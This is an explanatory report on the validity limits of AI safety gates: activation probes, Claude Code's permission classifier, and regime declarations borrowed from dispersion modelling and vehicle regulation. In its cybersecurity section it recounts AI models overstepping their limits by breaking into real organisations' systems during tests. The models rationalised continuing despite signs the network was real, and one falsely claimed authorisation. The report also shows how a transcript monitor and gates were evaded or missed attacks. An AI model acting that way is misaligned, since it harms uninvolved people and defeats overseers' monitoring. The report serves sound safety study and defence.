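Google has used these findings in probes that now check prompts from Gemini's users.

### High-stakes conversations

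Real prompts can differ from training data in ways other than length. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, to identify conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on conversations written by another language model, GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, which included medical notes and conversations about mental health.

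The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a gate has to use a particular threshold. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%.

Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, unlike in real traffic. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes (an invented share), a probe with these error rates would, in 10,000 conversations, catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones, miss 57 and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter, not the only check. The test cases were also fairly clear, because GPT-4o labelled the data and the researchers discarded conversations it rated as ambiguous.

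The best pooling method differed from the one for Gemini. Probes that averaged over the whole conversation did better than those that took a maximum, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on its context. A request for attack code, by contrast, can be harmful regardless of the text around it. So the right pooling method depends on the hazard as well as the length of the input.

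Single words caused some of the errors. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but the classification changed when the researchers removed "emergency". Placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a holiday in Barcelona could lower the score, much as added code hid attacks on Gemini.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best language model that worked from instructions alone. The comparison favours the probes because no language model received the same extra training. The result still suggests that a developer who moves a probe to a new setting should first collect some labelled examples there.

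### New languages and updated models

Researchers disagree about how well probes for harmful prompts carry over from English to languages with little text online. Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Aziz and colleagues found that activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in these languages as in English, even though the models refused far fewer harmful prompts in them. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the threshold was wrong, and recovered much of the lost refusal rate by resetting it with a few examples in each language.

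Balani and Panda argue that the harmless prompts in that study were too easy to recognise. They trained probes in English and tested them in nine other languages, first with harmless prompts that looked nothing like the harmful ones, then with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example of the second kind. These are the AUROC figures for one of their two models:

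| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

At 0.56, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap almost completely, so resetting the threshold would help little. Neither look-alike prompts in English nor easy prompts in Amharic would have revealed the problem, which appeared only with look-alike prompts in Amharic.

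Poor translation could explain part of the drop, because the researchers translated every prompt by machine. To check, they translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu and Vietnamese prompts matched about equally well, yet the AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. This is reasonable evidence that translation was not the main cause, but a comparison of overall wording could miss a single mistranslated word that makes a harmless request look harmful. The two test sets also contained different harmful prompts, so the look-alikes may not account for the whole difference.

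Training in more languages does not always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports retraining a harm probe on 6,000 examples in each of ten languages. Mean AUROC across four model families fell by 0.006, and only one family improved.

A probe can also stop working when the prompts stay the same but the developer changes the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Further training of the model often made them unreliable. The activations usually still contained the relevant information, but the probe's old weights no longer matched it. This failure isn't visible in the probe's output, so the paper recommends retesting probes whenever a developer changes the model's weights.

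### The gate on Claude Code's actions

Claude Code's automatic gate reads text instead of activations, but its error rates also vary with the test conditions. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on employees' sessions and 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders. In a later study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The gate missed 11% of these commands, while the testers approved 86%. The testers did worse as sessions went on, stopping only about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more requests.

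That study is strong evidence that the gate does better than a tired user when the danger is obvious. The 17% figure comes from harder cases. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

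Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested how three such gates handle unclear permission (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 128 tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, in which the request didn't make clear which items the agent could touch. Claude Code's gate approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%), while the gate in OpenAI's Codex approved 93% and the one in Qwen Code approved 80%. Claude Code's gate also blocked 37% of the permitted actions. With so few cases, the researchers found no significant evidence that any of the gates could distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

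The 54% is a rough figure, since two further runs on the same 24 actions gave 10 and 16 misses. The test was also harsh, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three agents broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked for old files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. Still, Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the user has not authorised as forbidden, so the gate should have blocked many of these actions because the requests were vague.

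Claude Code's gate improved greatly when Yang and colleagues added the missing rule, a sentence on what the agent could touch. It then missed 8% of the same forbidden actions and blocked only 2% of the permitted ones. The other two gates also improved but still missed 20% or more. The researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. Real users would probably leave some rules out, and nobody has tested the gates with incomplete rules.

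Using a stronger model did not remove the need for a clear rule. When a stronger model replaced the usual classifier, Claude Code's gate missed 1 of the 24 forbidden actions, down from 10. But the stronger model had refused to answer in the second stage, and the gate treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked by mistake rose from 23 to 134.

Claude Code's gate also lacks some of the information it would need to apply a clear rule. It does not read the results of the agent's commands, so when the agent cancels a job by number, the gate cannot identify the job's owner. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of including command results, using a common version of the gate that could run with different models. When the request stated the rule, including the results cut missed job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Without the rule, the results did not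 reduce missed actions overall. Identifying a job's owner helps only if the gate also has a rule for whose jobs the agent may cancel. The lack of such a rule may be why Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on employees' sessions when it could also read command results and the agent's own messages.

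## AI cybersecurity tests that assumed a closed network

Claude Code's gate had no rule for whose jobs an agent could cancel. Similarly, the instructions for several cybersecurity tests in 2026 did not specify whose computers the AI model could attack. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to find out how well it can break into systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from another machine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models were told they had no internet access but did have it, and broke into the systems of real organisations.

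The prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, which in effect permitted it to attack anything it could reach. That is safe on a closed network, where everything within reach belongs to the exercise, but on the internet it includes strangers' computers. This report interprets the permission as a rule used outside its valid conditions, like a plume formula applied in still air, though Anthropic does not use these terms. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, meaning that the models themselves acted wrongly. The open network explains how they reached real systems, but not why they continued after seeing evidence that the systems were real.

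### An assumption nobody checked

Irregular, a security-testing company, built all four exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about it until July. Nobody carefully tested every route to the internet before the runs or watched the logs during them. The models also lacked the filters that stop released models from helping with cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Like the fixed buffer zone at Satartia, that configuration protected outsiders only if an early assumption was right.

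On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

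That review covered 141,006 runs, of which six had led to a break-in. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six. The review also missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

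### What the models took the internet for

| Model | What it took the real systems for | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company taking part in the exercise | Copied user data and deleted a user account | The company's system stopped responding |
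| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, with targets for other contestants | Entered an unrelated organisation's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the software belonged to security companies, which were deliberately checking new packages for malware.

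Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881. About 50 actions later, it noted that one site looked real and that, if it was, publishing its software there would be a real and unacceptable attack. It still decided that the internet was probably simulated, citing that it did not recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates and that the systems showed the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. A model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so a correct date can look wrong to it. Mythos 5 never tested its conclusion systematically. When security scanners installed its software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

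Anthropic showed the outputs from this run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had treated about 1% as signs of a real network and 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the rest. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether each output was real. But asking directly also had less effect later in the run. When the researchers paused the transcript soon after the model had settled on its plan and asked about real-world effects, it acknowledged possible effects in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, it acknowledged them in almost none.

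The internal research model investigated more carefully. The test environment had shut down its target after 24 hours, so the model looked elsewhere and used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. The evidence was somewhat mixed, since some replies were implausibly fast and a well-known public data store was missing. Still, fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real network. The original model had read only 31% that way and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

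Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real rather than simulated. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the company's name nearly matched that of the fictional target. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted that authorisation, the model always conceded that nobody had.

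The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others, though the model rarely considered that the systems it attacked might belong to outsiders.

### Why the open network was only part of the cause

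In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed that the real systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. By then it had identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm).

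The strongest evidence that Mythos 5's stated belief did not control its actions comes from edited replays. The researchers returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It reliably gave up its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the software.

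Even a sincere belief that the network was probably simulated would have been a poor reason to continue, because continuing on a real network can harm people who never agreed to take part, while stopping in a simulation only leaves an exercise unfinished. At one point the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it estimated 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% without any new evidence.

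The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the fault lay in the supply chain for evaluations, since one company had built all the exercises. That explains how four models reached the internet, but other models made different choices from the same starting point. When Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 declined every time. These replays do not rank the models reliably, because they lasted only one turn and began with another model's actions already in the transcript. In replays of the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

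The replays also weakened the evidence from July that more advanced models might behave better. Anthropic had noted that the newest of the three models then under review, the internal research model, was the only one to stop on its own. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

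Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide evidence, coordinated with each other, or pursued any goal beyond solving the exercise. Tools that translate a model's internal activations into words sometimes indicated that Mythos 5 registered the network as real while writing that the network was simulated. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

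Anthropic did not find just one cause in training either. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. Anthropic had also left some early exercises out of Mythos 5's final training. These exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and Anthropic left them out partly because weak evidence suggested that they made models lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

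### What other safeguards would have caught

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of realism and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic has since built one, and in 150 runs Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The program that runs the test tries to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The simulation therefore gives only indirect evidence of what a model would do on a network it believed to be real, and this limitation is difficult to fix.

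The company also ran its existing safeguards on the transcripts of the three incidents disclosed in July. The filters on its released models would have stopped all three early, probably because the prompts described an attack exercise. They would block a properly isolated exercise for the same reason, which is why testers switch them off.

Claude Code's automatic gate would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The gate's instructions exempt the intended activities of capture-the-flag exercises, and the research model's run looked unusually like one. If that explains the low figure, the exemption relied on the same unchecked assumption as the models' permission to attack.

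A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated statements that the network was simulated had led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the monitor detected the research model's attack only from what that model had written about the harm.

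### Similar cases at other companies

Meta confirmed on 6 August that one of its models had also reached the internet during a test by Irregular and exploited a weakness in an outside service. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Irregular attributed this to the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini treated the three websites as within the scope of its test. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no information from them.

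The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, so checking the settings beforehand would probably not have stopped them. In tests that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August, Anthropic and OpenAI models were deliberately given internet access and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. ComplexDiscovery notes that these attempts failed and that no model escaped its test environment, and warns against confusing an escape with behaviour outside a test's scope.

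### What evaluators now check

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation and to monitor the model throughout. Testers should first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, to find weak points. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look outside the exercise for a way to finish it. Anthropic resumed testing by outside organisations on these terms.

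Anthropic now uses a classifier in its own tests to look for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal tests also found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to outside systems.

The responses elsewhere are less detailed. Google informed the affected organisations and revised its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* outlines the measures the company has taken and its plan for a white paper on running such tests securely. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the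 incidents.

Under Anthropic's new practices, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the new instruction still applies, while the old wording is false and gives the model a reason to think that what it sees is simulated. Prompts should also list the permitted targets and actions, so that permission no longer depends on what the model can reach.

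The replays suggest that such instructions work, but their effect can fade quickly. A note from the operator forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 from touching the real company's site at all, while a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of its permitted targets came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a limit stated once at the start could lose much of its effect long before the end.

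## How to state the valid regime of an AI gate

ALOHA's developers could state most of its limits in metres, minutes and metres per second. The limits of an AI gate are harder to state. In the cybersecurity tests, a permission that seemed safe turned out to be safe only if the network was closed. The dispersion cases offer some guidance, but part of it doesn't apply to AI gates because their inputs differ from weather.

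### How far the comparison with weather holds

Pasquill's method sorts all weather into six classes by wind speed and the state of the sky. No comparable short list of variables exists for AI inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens, and a gate can fail because of something as odd as the word "emergency" in a question about a food delivery.

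Dispersion modellers can also use physics to predict some effects of conditions they have never tested. If the wind speed halves, each metre of plume holds twice as much gas anywhere in the world. No such law predicts how a classifier trained in English will perform in Amharic. Developers can sometimes use arithmetic, since averaging over more tokens dilutes a short attack in any language. But the same long prompts made one Gemini probe miss attacks and another raise false alarms, so developers have to measure even the direction of the error for each gate.

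Modellers can still use the Prairie Grass measurements from the 1950s because air over flat grassland behaves as it did then. AI products change much faster. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists three subscription plans on which sessions started with the automatic gate on, which was correct for version 2.1.246 in August. By 12 November the product had reached version 2.1.322, and sessions started with the gate on under every plan. The gate's classifier changed too. Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the version Yang and colleagues tested in the autumn ran on Sonnet 5.

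An AI agent can try another route after a gate blocks it, which a gas cloud can't do. When Claude Code's gate blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. The user takes over after three blocks in a row. If the gate misses 17% of dangerous attempts and the agent makes three independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts are not independent, because the gate will probably block an identical command again but may miss a different route to the same result.

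Attackers look for such routes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks against Claude Code's gate, and Anthropic strengthened the gate in response. Anthropic reports that, on a second set of attacks it had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. So an update can improve a gate on average and still make it worse against some attacks.

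AI developers can write rare test cases at any time and replay a recorded action with one detail changed, as Yang and colleagues did. This gives them an advantage over meteorologists, who cannot control the weather. The ETEX team, for example, could not create a calm night or repeat an experiment under the same front.

The lessons from dispersion modelling that apply to AI gates are those that don't depend on physics. A test supports a gate only in the conditions it sampled, and a good average can hide a failure in a rare condition. A gate also can't take account of information it never receives. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project the command deletes only those files, but in another it also deletes the source code and the project's history, because a file that the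 command refers to contains different instructions.

A gate that reads only the request and the command must treat these two cases alike, so it either misses the dangerous one or blocks the harmless one. Over any set of such pairs, its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 100% on average. Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs, and the safety model TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold would block more of the dangerous commands, but also just as many more of the harmless ones.

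### What a declaration contains

A regime declaration states in writing a gate's valid regime, the evidence for that regime and the assumptions nobody checks. It serves the same purpose for a gate as the OECD's "defined domain of applicability" serves for a toxicity model. The example below is for a hypothetical classifier that approves a coding agent's file and network actions, and all its details are invented.

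| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Allow or block each command that deletes files, writes outside the project folder or sends data over the network |
| Versions | Gate 3.2 with agent model 7.1 |
| Tools and permissions | Command line and web access, from an ordinary user account with no passwords for live systems |
| Input length | Sessions of up to 100,000 tokens |
| Languages | Requests in English or Spanish |
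| Tasks | Writing, testing and tidying code in one project; no databases or live services |
| Missed hazards, by language | English: 0 of 240 (could be up to 1.2%). Spanish: 0 of 60 (up to 4.9%) |
| Missed hazards, by command | Plain commands: 0 of 285 (up to 1.0%). Commands that run a script: 0 of 15 (up to 18%) |
| False alarms | Plain commands: 12 of 2,000 (0.6%). Commands that run a script: 8 of 100 (8%) |
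| Likely error outside the range | Longer sessions: more missed hazards. Unfamiliar company servers: more false alarms. Other languages: unknown |
| Unchecked assumptions | Scripts do what their names suggest. The project folder holds nobody else's files |
| Expiry | 90 days after the tests |
| Void if | The gate, agent model, tools or permissions change, or someone finds a missed hazard within the stated range |

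The first entry also shows what the gate never checks, which here includes the agent's edits to any file inside the project. The permissions limit the damage from a miss. If a user gives the agent the password to a live database, the gate's error rate may stay the same, but each error becomes much more harmful.

Knowing the likely direction of error helps a user decide what to do near the edge of the range. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier in Claude Code's gate trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project that the user has already set up. It blocks uploads to a company's other storage until someone adds that storage to a list. A company with many servers can therefore expect false alarms at first, which are a nuisance but not a danger.

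Unchecked assumptions are the hardest entry to write, because people rarely notice what they take for granted. The unstated rules in the tests by Yang and colleagues were short. One allowed the agent to delete a file only if it was in the development environment, belonged to a user called Alex and was part of a particular software component. A developer could include a template for such a rule in the declaration, with blanks for the environment, owner and component.

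The list of events that void the declaration covers known changes, such as a new agent model, after which the developer can retest. The declaration also needs an expiry date because the way people use the agent can change gradually, with no single event to prompt a retest. It should lapse automatically, as the two-hour forecasts at Vandenberg do. Anthropic came close to this in August, when it published a comparison of its gate with the one in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic named the exact versions tested and warned that OpenAI had released a newer one that could change the results.

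### How many test cases a claim needs

The hypothetical gate caught all 300 dangerous actions in its test, but the table still allows for a miss rate of up to 18% in one condition. Suppose the true miss rate is p. If the cases are independent, the chance that the gate catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest miss rate they cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, is

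p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large. For 300 cases, this gives 1.0%. For the 15 cases in which the command ran a script, it gives 18%. A gate that missed one script command in ten would still have a 21% chance of catching all 15.

The 1% bound on the overall miss rate holds only if dangerous actions in use have the same mix as in the test, where 5% involved scripts. But dangerous actions could cluster in a rare condition, as vapour cloud explosions did in still air. If half of them involved scripts, a gate that missed 18% of the ones with scripts and none of the others would miss 9% of all dangerous actions.

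A rare condition therefore needs its own quota of test cases. To collect 300 dangerous script commands by random sampling, the developer would need about 6,000 dangerous actions, but would need only 285 more cases if they wrote the commands deliberately. A smaller quota is enough if a looser bound is acceptable. No misses in 59 cases puts the miss rate below 5%, and no misses in 29 puts it below 10%. A single miss in 300 cases raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

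Testing combinations of conditions takes many cases. If 60 of the 300 requests were in Spanish and 15 involved scripts, chance would put about three in both groups, and catching all three would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% for every combination of four session lengths, six languages and five kinds of task would take nearly 36,000 dangerous actions, and Anthropic had 52 real ones. A developer therefore has to choose which combinations to test, but testing none would be a mistake, because the probes that Balani and Panda studied failed badly only when an unfamiliar language coincided with harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

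Repeating an attack adds less evidence than trying a new one. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models with the automatic gate on, and none succeeded. If all 720 attempts against a model were independent, the upper bound on its true attack success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten repeats of each attack always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the bound would be 4.1%. The result is also weak evidence that the gate works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with it off.

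Testing a gate on large numbers of artificial cases has a similar weakness. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that no false alarms in 10,000 cases built from templates would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.04%. It also cautions that such a test measures a gate only on the kind of content it was designed for. Ten times as many cases from the same templates would lower the bound but would not extend the gate's valid regime.

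### Operational design domains

Makers of self-driving vehicles already have to write something like a regime declaration, called an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets the manufacturer set the conditions but lists some that the vehicle must recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. The vehicle must also anticipate leaving its domain and come to a safe stop when it reaches the boundary.

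The 2022 regulation kept the problem manageable by covering only vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. The developer of an AI gate can do the same by approving it for only a few kinds of task. But unlike a car, which can measure rain with a sensor, a gate that receives only a command may have no way to determine whose files the command would delete.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says manufacturers must describe the geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic of the vehicle's operating domain. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.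 The draft set no numerical standard for performance, so a manufacturer could describe its domain fully without publishing an error rate for each condition in it. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes wording for the accompanying guidance to clarify that the limits on one condition can depend on the value of another, since a speed that is safe in daylight, for example, may be unsafe in fog.

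*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed design domain for the machine learning part. The distinction is useful for AI gates because "requests in English" may describe the whole system, but the classifier may also receive file names and code comments in other languages, and its accuracy depends on all of its input.

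The guidance applies only to models that stay frozen after approval. A gate is frozen only between updates, so under such a rule every update would need a new assessment. EASA also wants the design domain to be complete, and an applicant must demonstrate this to get a system certified (Stefani, 2026). How to write the domain down is less settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a standard table because EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining these domains. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its approach with that of the car industry, which builds its domains from traffic scenarios.

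*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the idea to general AI models. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a model's risk for every possible use, and that aviation never tries to, since regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The proposed categories include the field of use, the people involved, how harm could occur and the assets at risk. These categories are useful for finding hazards, but a gate's developer would have to add conditions that affect accuracy, such as input length.

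### What AI developers publish

The closest thing an AI product has to a statement of its valid regime is spread across several documents. Developers publish each major model with a system card that describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 records the overeager behaviour that the automatic gate is meant to stop, but the gate's error rates appeared in two separate posts.

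Those posts contain much of what a declaration needs. They give separate miss rates for employees' sessions, artificial data leaks and obviously dangerous commands. After the work with Apollo Research, the gate missed 7% of the attacks written to defeat it, and Anthropic warns against treating this as the rate in ordinary use. It also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The gate's default rules partly enforce that advice by blocking the agent from releasing software to live systems. Neither post breaks down the error rates by language or sets an expiry date.

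Outside surveys can record a product's permissions, but they go out of date just as fast. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents and their safety features, described Claude Code as asking for approval by default before it edited files or ran commands. Within about six months, that was no longer the default for most subscriptions.

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that state the accuracy users can expect and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it. EASA has proposed detailed aviation specifications in response to these rules. The gate on an ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its developer could leave out this information about accuracy.

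### Whether anyone can list the variables in advance

A regime declaration may leave out the conditions that matter most because nobody thought of them, as with still air before the Buncefield explosion. An attacker will also look for conditions that the developer of an AI gate left out.

Even when a gate is restricted to familiar conditions, a case can fall within every stated range and still be outside the valid regime. Suppose the hypothetical gate handles only short English sessions about ordinary code. Those sessions still have features that the declaration does not mention, such as whether two people share the project folder.

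Random samples of real use offer some protection against conditions nobody listed, because they include those conditions about as often as they occur. If a gate catches all of 300 randomly chosen dangerous actions, the 1% bound holds for that mix of actions, even if nobody knows which features matter. The bound stops holding when the mix changes, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who picks the worst case. So a developer needs both a random sample and quotas for rare conditions, and should report the two results separately.

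Experiments can also reveal missing variables. A gate that reads only text cannot distinguish the paired projects that Wu and colleagues built, so its failures on them show what information it lacks. When the researchers ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed a language model the effects, the model blocked 84% of the harmful commands and only 1% of their harmless counterparts. Without that information, it had blocked 62% of the harmless ones.

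Yang and colleagues found that the wording of requests also affected how often agents attempted something forbidden. When the user named the item to act on, the three agents did so in at most 3% of requests. When the user gave only a range of tickets and did not limit the task to their own items, the share was 31% for two of the agents and 75% for the third. A developer can include the wording of requests in a declaration, and perhaps check it automatically.

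A gate's developer could also list tested conditions and known dangers, and treat everything else as untested. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) similarly divides a language model's possible text into what the system is for, what it must guard against, and a remainder that belongs to neither. Some of the remainder may be usable with restrictions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that may enter a dim corridor if it keeps below a set speed. Similarly, a coding agent working in an untested language could be allowed to make only changes that the user can undo.

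The objection therefore rules out any claim that the list is complete, so EASA's standard is a poor fit for gates that read free text. The declaration is still useful, because a user who knows which conditions the developer tested is better off than one who knows only an average. However, a completed form could make people trust a gate more than the evidence justifies. Developers can reduce that risk by listing the gaps they know about and by adding a condition after each missed hazard, as HSE did for petrol terminals after Buncefield.

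## How an AI gate can detect that it has left its regime, and what it should do

A gate needs a regime check and a fallback for cases that fail it, because a regime declaration does not stop anyone from using the gate outside the conditions it lists. ALOHA has both for heavy gases. Its check needs only one calculated number, but no single number works for a coding agent's commands, so developers have to combine several imperfect checks.

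### Range checks

The easiest check compares measurable properties of a case with the limits in the declaration. For the hypothetical coding gate described earlier, a short program could confirm that the session is under 100,000 tokens, that the request is in English or Spanish, and that nobody has changed the gate or the agent since the tests. If a case breaks a limit, the program can report which one.

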